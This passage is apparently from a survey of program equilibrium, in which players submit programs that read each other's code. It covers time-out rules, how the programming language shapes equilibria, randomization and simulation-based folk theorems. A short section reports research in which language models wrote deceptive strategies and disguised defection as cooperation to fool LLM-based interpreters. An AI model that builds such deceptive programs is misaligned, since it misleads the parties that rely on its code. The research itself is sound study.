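By itself, this definition counts any pair of programs as an equilibrium if each program loops whenever the other isn't the expected one. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program loops, so the switch doesn't count. That leaves the expected program as player 1's only option, which makes it trivially the best. The penalty for both players had to be severe enough to deter player 1, but this definition rules out switches without assigning any payoff to looping. As a result, even an outcome that both players would gladly leave is an equilibrium.

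This rule is a convenience for studying programs that do halt. It corresponds to no real event, since something always happens when no answer arrives. For simulation-based programs in general, Cooper and colleagues add a condition to exclude strategic looping.

Programs halt against each other *output independently* if they halt against one another almost surely, and still do so even when any one program p is replaced with any other program that halts almost surely on every input on which p does.

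The pair that gives player 1 nothing fails this test. An unconditional defector halts on every input, so player 1 may switch to it, but player 2's program loops when it reads the defector's text. The ordinary CliqueBot passes because it compares the two programs' texts and halts whether or not they match.

The restriction on replacements keeps the condition from excluding harmless programs. Suppose player 1 submits M and player 2 submits an unconditional cooperator. If M replaced the cooperator, the two copies of M would run each other forever. This isn't a fault in player 1's M, which halts against any program that returns a move. The restriction rules out this replacement because the cooperator halts when it reads M's text, while M doesn't halt when it reads its own.

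For two players, the condition restores the usual lower bound on payoffs. That bound relies on player 1 being able to switch to a program that ignores its input and guarantees the minimax value. This program halts on every input, so it is a permitted replacement for whatever player 1 submitted. By the condition, player 2's program still halts against it, so player 1 can deviate this way. An equilibrium must therefore give player 1 at least the minimax value.

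The condition blocks threats, but it doesn't define a payoff for a player who switches to a program that loops on its own, so that choice can't be ranked against others. Cooper and colleagues prove that their ε-grounded programs without shared randomness meet the condition. Requiring every permitted program to halt, as Tennenholtz does, would have the same effect on the bound, but it would exclude these programs, which halt with probability 1 but could in principle run forever.

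### When one program stalls because it is running another

Penalizing only the player whose program loops may seem fairest, but checking which programs fail to halt doesn't always identify that player. Suppose player 1 submits M, which runs the opponent's program and waits for its move, and player 2 submits a program that loops forever when it reads M's text. Then neither program returns a move, although only player 2's contains a loop.

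A referee could try to decide whom to penalize by following the chain of simulations to the last program. In this case, that program is player 2's, so the referee would penalize player 2. When two copies of M play each other, however, the chain never ends and neither program's text contains a loop, so the referee has no reason to penalize one player and not the other.

A simpler rule penalizes every player whose program fails to return a move, as Fortnow's does. It sometimes penalizes player 1 for player 2's loop, but player 1 can avoid this by not running player 2's program. An unconditional defector always returns a move, so the usual bound for the Prisoner's Dilemma still holds as long as a defector gets at least 1 when the opponent loops. The rule puts simulation at a disadvantage, because M risks a penalty whenever it meets an unfamiliar program, while CliqueBot reads the same program's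 text and defects at no risk.

With unlimited time and deterministic programs, player 2 cannot make M fail to halt unless player 2's own program also fails to halt. With a deadline, a program can finish just in time while every program that simulates it finishes late, so only the simulating player is penalized. Tennenholtz's penalty for invalid texts avoids this problem because a text's validity does not depend on the opponent.

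### How contests have scored time-outs

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. Each program had ten seconds to answer and played every other entry once. A program that ran out of time, crashed or returned something other than a move got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. If one program defected and the other timed out, the defector therefore got 1 and the other program got 0.

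This rule handles threats well because looping leaves a player with a lower payoff than defecting would and hurts the opponent no more. In the pair of programs at the start of this section, player 1 would get 1 by defecting, so the threat fails.

But a program could still use delay to hurt its opponent under this rule. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* and its comments describe one of the 21 entries, which cooperated with simple unconditional cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 instead of 1. Quinn, who submitted the entry, still got 1 and explained that the aim was to lower the other program's score. Lowering a rival's score helps in a tournament with one winner, but it achieves nothing in a program game, where players care only about their own payoffs.

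Several other entries ran a timer alongside the simulation and defected if the opponent took too long. Quinn's program may also have lost points by being slow. One program that timed out against Quinn's had cooperated with an entry that defected against everyone, so it might have cooperated with a faster defector too.

Quinn's entry scored 33 in the official run. The top three entries, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. When a reader repeated the tournament 100 times, Quinn's entry had the highest average, 37.08, and the official winner came third with 34.95. The reruns do not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of defecting against nearly everyone.

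One commenter proposed giving both players −1 in future if a program failed to halt, so that nobody would benefit from making an opponent run forever. This rule would have removed Quinn's reason to wait, but it makes looping an effective threat. The danger is smaller in a contest with secret entries, because a threat can only influence players who know about it when they choose their programs.

The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a tournament with a much harsher rule, set out in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games. A program that took more than one second to answer, produced an error, or made an invalid move lost the whole tournament. The organizer, Isaac King, then reset all the scores and started again without it. Of 62 submissions, 42 survived.

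Most of the programs that King removed after the start had simple coding errors. But King removed bot 46 "for daring to simulate bot 42", without saying whether it had crashed or run out of time. Only the simulating player was penalized, as bot 42 stayed in and finished with 66 points, above the average of 59.5.

Despite the risk, the winning program simulated its opponent to predict its next move and how it would respond to two defections in a row. It played tit for tat against opponents that would cooperate but retaliate if it defected, and defected against all others. It scored 85, one point more than each program would have earned if all had cooperated. Filan, whose entry came third, recalled that for contestants who couldn't write a program that clever, simple checks on the opponent's text were better than nothing.

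For the sequel, Manifold replaced disqualification with a forfeit of the single game. A program with no answer after one second got 0, and its opponent got 3 whatever move it had made. Mutual cooperation gave each program 2 and mutual defection gave each 1, so 3 was the highest payoff in the game. Fortnow's rule would give a cooperator only 2 when the opponent never answers. Manifold's rule makes looping useless as a threat, but it gives players a direct reason to stall, because making an opponent late is worth more than cooperating with it.

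The new rules included a function that ran the opponent under a time limit and reported if no answer came. A program could now simulate a slow opponent without necessarily forfeiting, though it might learn nothing. Before the first round, the winner of the earlier tournament tested the function with a limit of 200 milliseconds and found that it regularly timed out even on simple programs.

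## How the programming language changes which equilibria exist

The programming language determines which agreements players can write and which programs they can switch to, so adding programs to it can create or destroy equilibria. An equilibrium between two old programs survives only if neither player would gain by switching to a new program. Any new equilibrium must contain at least one new program, because a pair of old programs that is an equilibrium in the larger language was already one in the smaller language.

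Which equilibria exist depends on what the permitted programs can do, not on how players write them down. Fortnow's players could use C, Java or Basic, and Critch and colleagues describe their results as independent of the programming language.

### From constant programs to text comparison

If the language contains only constant programs, such as Tennenholtz's DO(1, 0) for cooperation and DO(0, 1) for defection, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

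Adding CliqueBot to these two programs creates one more equilibrium, in which both players submit CliqueBot and get 3. Other equilibrium outcomes require other programs. For example, one player can cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, but only if the language can express the probability 0.6. If programs could compare texts but not randomize, and each player submitted a single program, the only equilibrium outcomes would be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because the other two combinations of moves give one player less than the minimax value. Tennenholtz's folk theorem therefore requires a language with both text comparison and probabilities.

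### Eight programs that test behavior

A language can also let programs test each other's behavior instead of comparing texts. Van der Hoek and his coauthors point out that such tests do not depend on wording. If player 2 changes "cooperate if player 1 cooperates" to "cooperate unless player 1 fails to cooperate", mutual cooperation is still a coherent outcome.

But the choice of tests matters, as eight programs from Duclaux and colleagues show. None of them compares texts. In the table, one program exploits another if it defects while the other cooperates. M, from the first section, runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move. DupocBot and CupodBot have the same large limit on proof length.

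| Program | Rule | Against its own copy | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates | cooperates | DefectBot, DBot, EBot |
| DefectBot | always defects | defects | none |
| TitForTatBot | copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot | cooperates | OBot |
| DBot | plays the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot | defects | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot |
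| OBot | cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | defects | none |
| EBot | cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or M | cooperates | TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot |
| DupocBot | cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it | cooperates | none |
| CupodBot | defects if it can prove that the opponent defects against it | defects | DupocBot |

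DupocBot exploits DBot and EBot only if certain proofs don't fit within its length limit, and whether they fit is an open question. If they do fit, DupocBot and its opponent cooperate in both matchups.

When two copies of a program cooperate, each player gets 3. A player can get more only by defecting while the other program cooperates, which gives 4. Two cooperating copies are therefore an equilibrium exactly when the program never cooperates with a permitted program that defects against it.

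Suppose the language contains only CooperateBot, DefectBot and TitForTatBot. Two TitForTatBots are then an equilibrium, because a player who switches gets 3 with CooperateBot or 1 with DefectBot. Adding OBot destroys this equilibrium:

1. TitForTatBot runs OBot against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it passes both of OBot's tests and OBot cooperates with it. TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with OBot.
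2. OBot runs TitForTatBot against CooperateBot and DefectBot. TitForTatBot cooperates with the former and defects against the latter, so it fails the second test and OBot defects.
3. The player with OBot gets 4, and the player with TitForTatBot gets 0.

No other cooperative equilibrium takes its place if each player submits a single program. The best reply to TitForTatBot is now OBot, the best reply to OBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. The only pair of programs that are best replies to each other is two DefectBots. So this language of four programs supports less cooperation than a language with only three of them.

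Adding DupocBot makes cooperation possible again, because it cooperates with a copy of itself and none of the other programs can exploit it. It is the only one of the eight programs with both properties.

Because adding strictly dominated programs leaves the equilibria unchanged, Duclaux and colleagues did not study a much larger set of programs. A program is strictly dominated if some other program does better against every permitted opponent. But whether a program is dominated also depends on the language. For example, before OBot is added, CooperateBot never does better than TitForTatBot. After OBot is added, CooperateBot gets 3 against it and TitForTatBot gets 0.

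In a language whose programs can quote any text, no program that halts is strictly dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For any such program X, the language contains a second program that cooperates if its opponent's text is X and defects otherwise. Against this second program, X gets at least 3 and every other program gets at most 1. A large language may therefore have equilibria that can't be found from a small sample of its programs. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the set of programs, although they found fully cooperative equilibria in sets of seven, ten and twelve.

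### Equilibria that survive any addition

None of the eight programs exploits OBot, but a new program could do so by cooperating with CooperateBot and DefectBot and defecting against every other text. It would pass both of OBot's tests, so OBot would cooperate while the new program defected. TitForTatBot has the same weakness. Both programs choose their move based on how the opponent plays against another program, which may differ from how it plays against them.

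CliqueBot and DupocBot do not have this weakness, because neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it. No player can get more than 3 against either of them, whatever programs are added to the language.

The programs behind Tennenholtz's folk theorem also remain in equilibrium when the language is extended, because they punish every unexpected text in the same way. As long as the programs always halt and draw their moves independently, adding to a language with text comparison cannot remove any of the payoffs these programs support.

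### Probabilities with finitely many digits

Tennenholtz's grammar permits any real number as a probability, but players can only submit programs written as finite texts. These texts can be listed from shortest to longest, so there are only countably many. The folk theorem's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma fill a two-dimensional region, which has uncountably many points. Since each pair of programs yields one point, the programs can achieve almost none of these payoffs.

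Programs can still come as close to any of them as the players like. Mathematicians call the set of outcomes that programs can reach *dense* in this case, and Fortnow says his programs reach only a dense subset of the possible outcomes, partly for this reason.

Suppose the language stores probabilities with three binary digits, so they must be multiples of 1/8. A player who wants to cooperate 60% of the time can choose 5/8 (62.5%). If the other player always cooperates, the payoffs are 3.375 and 1.875 instead of 3.4 and 1.8. This is still an exact equilibrium, because the second player would get at most 1 by switching.

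The direction of rounding matters at the edge of the region. If the favored player cooperates a third of the time, the other player's expected payoff is 1. Rounding 1/3 up to 3/8 raises that payoff to 1.125, but rounding it down to 2/8 lowers it to 0.75, and the other player would then do better to defect.

In some games, limited precision leaves no equilibrium at all, even if players may submit any program in Tennenholtz's language that meets the limit. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie:

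1. A program in this language responds to every unexpected text with the same probabilities. With finitely many binary digits, these cannot all be exactly 1/3.
2. Some move therefore has a positive expected payoff against that response. If a program plays rock and paper with probability 3/8 each and scissors with probability 2/8, for example, always playing paper yields 3/8 − 2/8 = 1/8.
3. Each player can secure a positive payoff by switching to such a move, so an equilibrium would have to give both players more than 0. But their payoffs always add up to 0.

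With k binary digits, a program can only approximate probabilities of 1/3, and even the closest approximation lets an opponent gain 2⁻ᵏ. Players who ignore gains that small can treat the approximation as an equilibrium, and Tennenholtz says his results can be adapted to finite precision. A language that stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers avoids the problem in this game, because it can express 1/3 exactly.

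### Parameters in place of program text

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces program texts with lists of numbers, called parameters. Each player i chooses a list θᵢ from a set Θᵢ. A fixed rule for each player, called the semantics, turns all the players' parameters into probabilities for that player's actions. The semantics acts as the programming language because it gives the parameters their meaning.

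The sets Θᵢ must be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The semantics must be continuous, so a tiny change in the parameters cannot cause a jump in the probabilities. Todorov and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists if players can randomize over their parameters. An equilibrium without randomization exists if each player's payoff is also *quasiconcave* in their own parameters. This means that, whatever the other players choose, the parameters that give the player at least a given payoff form a convex set, for any payoff level.

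These results guarantee an equilibrium but not a cooperative one. Continuity also excludes CliqueBot, which cooperates only when the parameters match exactly, because the smallest difference makes its probability of cooperation jump from 1 to 0.

Cooperation has to come from a gradual response instead. In the main example, each player chooses one number between −B and B, and player 1 cooperates with probability

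p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Player 2's rule is the same with the two players' parameters exchanged. The coupling γ, which the players cannot change, determines how strongly each player's move responds to the other's parameter.

Todorov and colleagues study players who start near θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and repeatedly adjust their own parameter in the direction that raises their own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, player 1's expected payoff is (1 − p₁) + 3p₂. Near the starting point, raising θ₁ by a small amount h raises p₁ by about h/4 and p₂ by about γh/4, so player 1's expected payoff changes by about (3γ − 1)h/4. Both players move toward cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and toward defection if it is below 1/3.

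Players can move toward cooperation without ending up in equilibrium. Let B = 5 and γ = 0.7. If both players choose 5, they almost always cooperate and each gets about 3. If player 1 switches to −5, they cooperate with probability σ(−1.5), or about 18%, while player 2 still cooperates with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%. This raises player 1's expected payoff to about 3.27. Todorov and colleagues found the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a higher payoff for exploiting a cooperator, where switching gained a player about 1. With γ = 1.5, player 1's payoff rises until θ₁ reaches 5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both games.

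A more flexible version adds a small neural network to the semantics and uses separate coefficients for a player's sensitivity to their own parameter and to the other player's. The ratio of the second coefficient to the first replaces γ. When the learning process could also adjust these coefficients, it reached high payoffs if the ratio started at 1.5, but not reliably if both coefficients started at 0.

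The cooperative equilibrium at γ = 1.5 depends on a restriction that ordinary programs do not have. Player 1 cannot defect without lowering θ₁, which also makes player 2 less likely to cooperate. Suppose the language also let player 1 multiply the effect of θ₁ on their own move by −5, while player 2's rule still responded only to θ₁ itself. With both parameters at 5, player 1 would almost always defect and player 2 would almost always cooperate. Player 1 would then get nearly 4, so cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

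### When the program is a neural network or a prompt

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) suggests treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The definition of a program game must specify which of these a player can choose. If players choose the weights, the game resembles Todorov and colleagues' model, but with far more parameters. If they choose only the prompt, the language model acts as the interpreter, and the available programs are the behaviors prompts can produce in it.

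*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) takes the second approach. Each player has a fixed language model and chooses a prompt. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium exists if the sets of prompts are finite, though players may have to randomize over prompts.

The available prompts can change the equilibrium even in a simple game. In a rock-paper-scissors example from *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), the equilibrium prompts do not make the models play each move a third of the time. One cautious prompt leads a model to play rock 25% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 25%. Always playing scissors would earn 0.25 per game against it, but a player can do this only if they have a prompt that makes their model always choose scissors. With too few prompts, a pair of prompts can be an equilibrium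 simply because no available prompt would produce a better response.

CliqueBot is also less reliable when the programs are prompts. Its guarantee holds only if identical texts behave identically, which requires the same interpreter to run both. If the players use different models, one may cooperate and the other defect even with identical prompts. To be safe, CliqueBot would have to compare the models and their settings as well as the prompts.

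A language model could instead predict what the opponent's program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that infer the meaning of an opponent's code without a formal proof. Like other tests of behavior, this could recognize cooperation in programs that are written differently. It could also work on programs too opaque for proofs, as simulation can.

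But an approximate interpreter lacks DupocBot's guarantee, so players may try to make defection look like cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games where players could read each other's code. The models produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

Players may not gain from deception even if their models sometimes misjudge programs. Suppose both players use a model that cooperates if it judges the opponent's program to be cooperative, and each model recognizes the other as cooperative 90% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is then 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.8. A player who switches to a disguised program that always defects expects 1 + 3e, where e is the probability that the disguise works. Switching raises the player's expected payoff only if e is above 0.6. A low average error rate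 on ordinary programs does not show that cooperation is stable, because a player can choose the best disguise that the language allows, and that disguise may work more than 60% of the time.

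## Randomized programs, mixed choices of program and shared randomness

Chance can enter a program game in three places. In Tennenholtz's model, a program's output can be random. In Fortnow's, players can choose at random among deterministic programs. In one of the models that Cooper and colleagues study, every program can read the same sequence of random numbers. Where chance enters affects whether players can coordinate their random moves and how severely they can punish a deviation.

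### Moves that need coordinating

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), consider two firms that each decide whether to enter a market:

| | Firm 2: in | Firm 2: out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: in** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Firm 1: out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does better by entering, whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both enter and each gets 1. If exactly one firm entered, chosen by a fair coin that both could see, each would get 5 on average.

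Programs that draw their moves independently can't achieve this. If each firm enters with probability p, each expects

p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 9p².

Each firm's expected payoff is highest at p = 5/9, where it is 2 7/9. Both firms then enter 31% of the time, and neither enters 20% of the time. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, 2 7/9 each is the highest equal payoff in equilibrium if each firm submits a single program and the programs share no random numbers.

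### Combining two random bits

Fortnow and Kalai and colleagues get around this by having players put random numbers into what they submit. The simplest version needs one bit from each firm:

1. Each firm tosses a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into its program before submitting it.
2. Each program checks that the other program's text is the expected one, ignoring the bit. If it isn't, the program enters the market.
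3. If the text is as expected, the program reads the other firm's bit and combines it with its own by exclusive-or. The result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.
4. If the result is 0, firm 1 enters and firm 2 stays out. If it is 1, they do the reverse.

| Firm 1's bit | Firm 2's bit | Exclusive-or | Who enters | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | firm 1 | 10, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | firm 2 | 0, 10 |
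| 1 | 0 | 1 | firm 2 | 0, 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | firm 1 | 10, 0 |

Neither firm can bias the result. Suppose firm 2 writes 1 with probability b instead of tossing a fair coin. The bits differ if firm 1 wrote 0 and firm 2 wrote 1, or the reverse, so the probability that firm 2 gets to enter is

½b + ½(1 − b) = ½.

A firm that changes anything else in its program makes the other firm enter, and then gets at most 1 instead of 5.

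Each firm flips a coin to choose its bit so that the other can't predict it. If firm 1 always wrote 0, firm 2 would always write 1 and take the whole market. The firms must also choose without knowing each other's bits, because if firm 2 could read firm 1's program before submitting its own, it could pick the bit that lets it enter. Kalai and colleagues mention a cryptographic remedy for ordinary contracts. Each party hides its bit in a large number that is the product of two primes for 0 or three for 1, and reveals the factors only after both have signed.

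Longer strings allow other probabilities. With three bits from each firm, the exclusive-or has eight equally likely results, and the programs could assign five of them to firm 1 and three to firm 2. With n bits, they can use any probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ⁿ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a version with real numbers between 0 and 1, in which the programs add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.

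Fortnow notes that players could get similar results in Tennenholtz's model if they could choose among programs at random. But the programs would need a richer language than Tennenholtz's, because a program that can only test whether two whole texts are equal cannot tell whether the other program is a deviation or an expected program with a different bit.

Players who choose at random among finitely many programs can't reach every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the upper edge of the feasible region, one player can gain only if the other loses, at a fixed rate, so the players are in effect playing a zero-sum game. Kalai and colleagues use this to sketch a proof that a finite set of programs can produce only finitely many equilibrium payoffs on such an edge, which contains infinitely many points.

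### Visible and private draws

Moving the random choice from the program to the player leads to coordination, and it may also let the opponent's program find out the result of that choice.

In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0. If a program chooses its move by tossing a coin while it runs, and no other program can see the result, its player's expected payoff is 1 against any opponent. An opponent's program can simulate it, but the simulation makes a fresh toss, which matches the actual one only half the time.

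Fortnow's programs cannot toss coins. A player can toss a coin before submitting a program and use the result to choose between "always heads" and "always tails", but the program's text reveals that choice. Fortnow's punishing program runs the submitted program and plays the side that beats its move, which holds the deviating player to a payoff of 0. A program with a pseudorandom generator is no safer if its text contains the seed, because the punisher can compute the same sequence.

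The lower bound allows very unequal equilibria. Suppose the players use three-bit strings to let player 1 win in seven of the eight cases. Player 1 expects 1.75 and player 2 expects 0.25, minus Fortnow's small penalty for running time. Player 2 can't gain by switching, because any other program gets 0. If programs could toss private coins, player 2 would switch to one that does and expect 1.

Kalai and colleagues also use deterministic programs, which they call commitment devices, but a deviating player in their model can still get 1. Each device contains a plan for correlated play, a random number and a fallback move. If both devices contain the same plan, their two random numbers together select the moves from it. Otherwise, both players make their fallback moves. In equilibrium, each player has drawn the fallback move at random from the strategy that holds the other player to the minimax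 value.

Kalai and colleagues call the commitments *voluntary* because a player can also play the base game without committing. The other player's device cannot respond to a move chosen this way, so a coin toss made in advance to choose the move stays private.

This gives four combinations. The last column shows the lowest payoff a player can get in an equilibrium of matching pennies.

| Where chance enters | Can players correlate their moves? | Limit on punishment | Highest equal payoffs in the entry game | Lowest payoff in matching pennies |
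|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's output (Tennenholtz) | no | minimax value | 2 7/9 | 1 |
| The player's choice of device, with fallback moves hidden (Kalai and colleagues) | yes | minimax value | 5 | 1 |
| The player's choice of program, which others can run (Fortnow) | yes | the most a player can guarantee with one visible move | close to 5 | close to 0 |
| A shared sequence, plus a private one for each program (Cooper and colleagues) | yes | minimax value | 5 | 1 |

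The table's entry for Cooper and colleagues assumes that programs don't use endless loops as threats. Their folk theorem also requires payoffs strictly above the minimax value. It therefore doesn't apply to matching pennies, where the payoffs always add up to 2 and so can't both exceed the players' minimax values. Both players can still submit programs that toss private coins in that game.

### Simulation with a shared random sequence

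In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes the shared sequence as random numbers that a central party gives to every program. Cooper and colleagues use this sequence to coordinate the improved ε-grounded programs. These programs simulate T earlier rounds, where T is how many numbers in the sequence come before the first one below ε.

Because the sequence is shared, programs with the same ε get the same T and simulate the same history. If one program detects a deviation, so do all the others, and they can punish it together. They can also use the history to determine which round they are in. In the entry game, firm 1 could enter in odd-numbered rounds and firm 2 in even-numbered ones. With ε = 0.1, the actual move is in an odd round about 53% of the time, so firm 1's payoff is about 5.26 and firm 2's is about 4.74. A different sequence of turns can give each firm exactly 5 if ε is small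 enough.

Private random numbers could make these predictions wrong, because a simulated program might use them differently from the actual program. Cooper and colleagues therefore have programs run one another in a mode that returns a special symbol instead of a move if the simulated program reads its private numbers. Other programs can treat this symbol as a deviation. The mode checks only whether a program reads the numbers, because no algorithm can always determine whether they affect its move.

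Cooper and colleagues prove that if all but one of the players submit these programs with the same ε, the expected payoffs equal ε times the total payoffs in a matching repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. This requires only that the programs halt almost surely against one another. They use this result to derive a full folk theorem, which states that for any number of players, any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax value arise in an equilibrium of these programs.

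### Three pirates

Without shared randomness, simulation is less powerful. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate (C), defect (D) or hire a lawyer (L):

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one with the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.
- If at least two hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
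- If anyone defects and at most one pirate hires a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets 0.

Two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so a payoff of 10 each is strictly individually rational. With a shared sequence, all three can submit a program that cooperates if everyone has cooperated in every simulated round and otherwise hires a lawyer.

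Suppose one pirate deviates from this. If the first deviation occurs in the actual round, the others haven't seen it in time and the pirate gains at most 4. If it occurs in an earlier, simulated round, both others hire lawyers and the pirate loses at least 1. Any round that the programs reach is the actual one with probability ε and an earlier one with probability 1 − ε. The pirate therefore cannot gain if

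4ε ≤ 1 − ε,

which means ε is at most 1/5.

If each program has only its own random sequence, it can't read the other programs' numbers, so when it runs those programs it gives them shortened versions of its own sequence. Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that finds the first number below ε and defects if the next number is below 3/4.

The other programs remove numbers only from the front of their sequences, and never remove the first number below ε. So all the simulations that pirate 2's program runs use the same next number, and pirate 1 defects in all the simulated rounds or in none. The same is true of pirate 3's program, which has different numbers. Each program detects the deviation with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of whether pirate 1 actually defects.

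Suppose both programs respond to a detected defection by hiring a lawyer. The probability that both do so is at most 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, or 13 on average. The expected payoff is at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10 3/4.

Defecting in response doesn't work either. Pirate 1 comes first in the order and so gets 14 from every defection. The quarter of the time that pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 if neither of the others defects, which has a probability of at least 1/16. The expected payoff is at least

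(3/4) × 14 + (1/4) × (1/16) × 10 = 10 21/32.

Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments is no better. Pirate 1 therefore gets more than 10 no matter how the others respond, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

With a shared sequence, the trick fails because all three programs use the same number to decide whether pirate 1 defects. When pirate 1 defects, the other two pirates have already seen the defection in their simulations and hired lawyers, unless T was 0. With ε = 0.1, pirate 1 expects only about 9.6.

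### Which equilibria survive without shared numbers

The pirates' problem limits what these programs can do in other games too. Suppose player 1 should play strategy s₁ but instead plays d with probability q, using the same kind of trick. Player 2 detects this with probability at most q, independently of whether player 1 actually deviates. Let R(d) be the strategy with which player 2 responds to the observed moves. If player 1's agreed payoff is v₁, an equilibrium requires a response rule R such that

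u₁((1 − q)s₁ + qd, (1 − q)s₂ + qR(d)) ≤ v₁

for every q and d. With more players, each of the others detects the deviation independently. Cooper and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for each player, and that a slightly stronger one is sufficient: the deviation must cost the player at least some fixed multiple of q. A small enough ε then makes detection almost as likely as the deviation.

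A trust game shows why the condition matters even with two players. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4.

| | Player 2: greedy | Player 2: fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: keep** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1: send** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Both players would prefer sending and returning to player 1 keeping the money. But suppose player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1 keeps the money whenever a simulation shows greed. Player 2 then expects

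(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

With q = 1/4, this is $2.25 instead of $2. For small q, player 1 mostly punishes when player 2 would have been fair, so the punishment costs player 2 only $2, while player 2 gains $4 from an undetected act of greed.

A different simulation program solves this. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair and never simulates anything. Player 1's program runs it twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs are fair. If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability q, player 2 expects

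(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. Player 1 can run two independent simulations without causing endless branching because player 2's program doesn't start any of its own.

Even without shared random numbers, the improved programs can sustain more equilibria than the original ε-grounded programs, which see only one earlier move. In a milder trust game, a greedy player 2 keeps $4 and returns $2, while a charitable one keeps $2 and returns $4. Player 2's program can be charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones. Player 1's program sends the money unless it has just seen player 2 be greedy in an odd round. Each player then gets about $3 on average. The original programs cannot sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 mixes greed and charity, because they can't check whether player 2 is being greedy more often than agreed.

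### Games in which independence does no harm

Payoffs are *additively separable* when each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's move, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. In such games, correlation between the players' moves doesn't affect their expected payoffs. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation programs without shared random numbers can then sustain any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax value.

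This solves the three-player game in which the programs with a single simulation failed, where players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. The improved programs have access to the whole simulated history, so player 1's program can identify the first defector and move 3 from that player to the other. Players 2 and 3 also defect once anyone has defected. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε) in expectation, half from player 1's transfer and half from player 3's defection. Player 2 therefore doesn't benefit from defecting if ε is at most 1/6.

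The pirates' payoffs are not additively separable, because one lawyer achieves nothing against a defector but two impose a fair split. It therefore matters whether pirates 2 and 3 hire lawyers at the same time.

### Why more simulation does not always help

Cooper and colleagues prove that no *simulationist* programs can preserve the pirates' cooperation, even though two independent simulations were enough in the first trust game. These are programs that use the other submitted programs only by running them. The inputs for these runs may include the submitted programs and other simulationist programs. If a program could test its opponent against a program that compares texts, the opponent's move could reveal details of the opponent's text, and the program would no longer be relying on behavior alone.

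The theorem assumes that the programs have no shared random numbers and that they don't use endless loops as threats. The proof measures how many levels of simulation a program starts in a given run, which is its depth. If a player deviates only at depth t or more, another program can detect this only if its own depth is at least t + 1. Applied to the pirates, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let t be the largest number for which pirate 1's program has depth t or more with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at these depths.
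2. The others can't deter this by defecting, because pirate 1 gets at least (3/4) × 14 = 10.5. They have to hire lawyers.
3. Let p be the probability that pirate 1 defects and s the probability that pirate 2 detects it. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, deterrence requires 4p(1 − s) ≤ s. Since p is at least 3/4, s must also be at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must therefore have depth t + 1 or more with probability at least 3/4.
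4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects at depth t + 1 or more. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must have depth t + 2 or more with probability at least 3/4.
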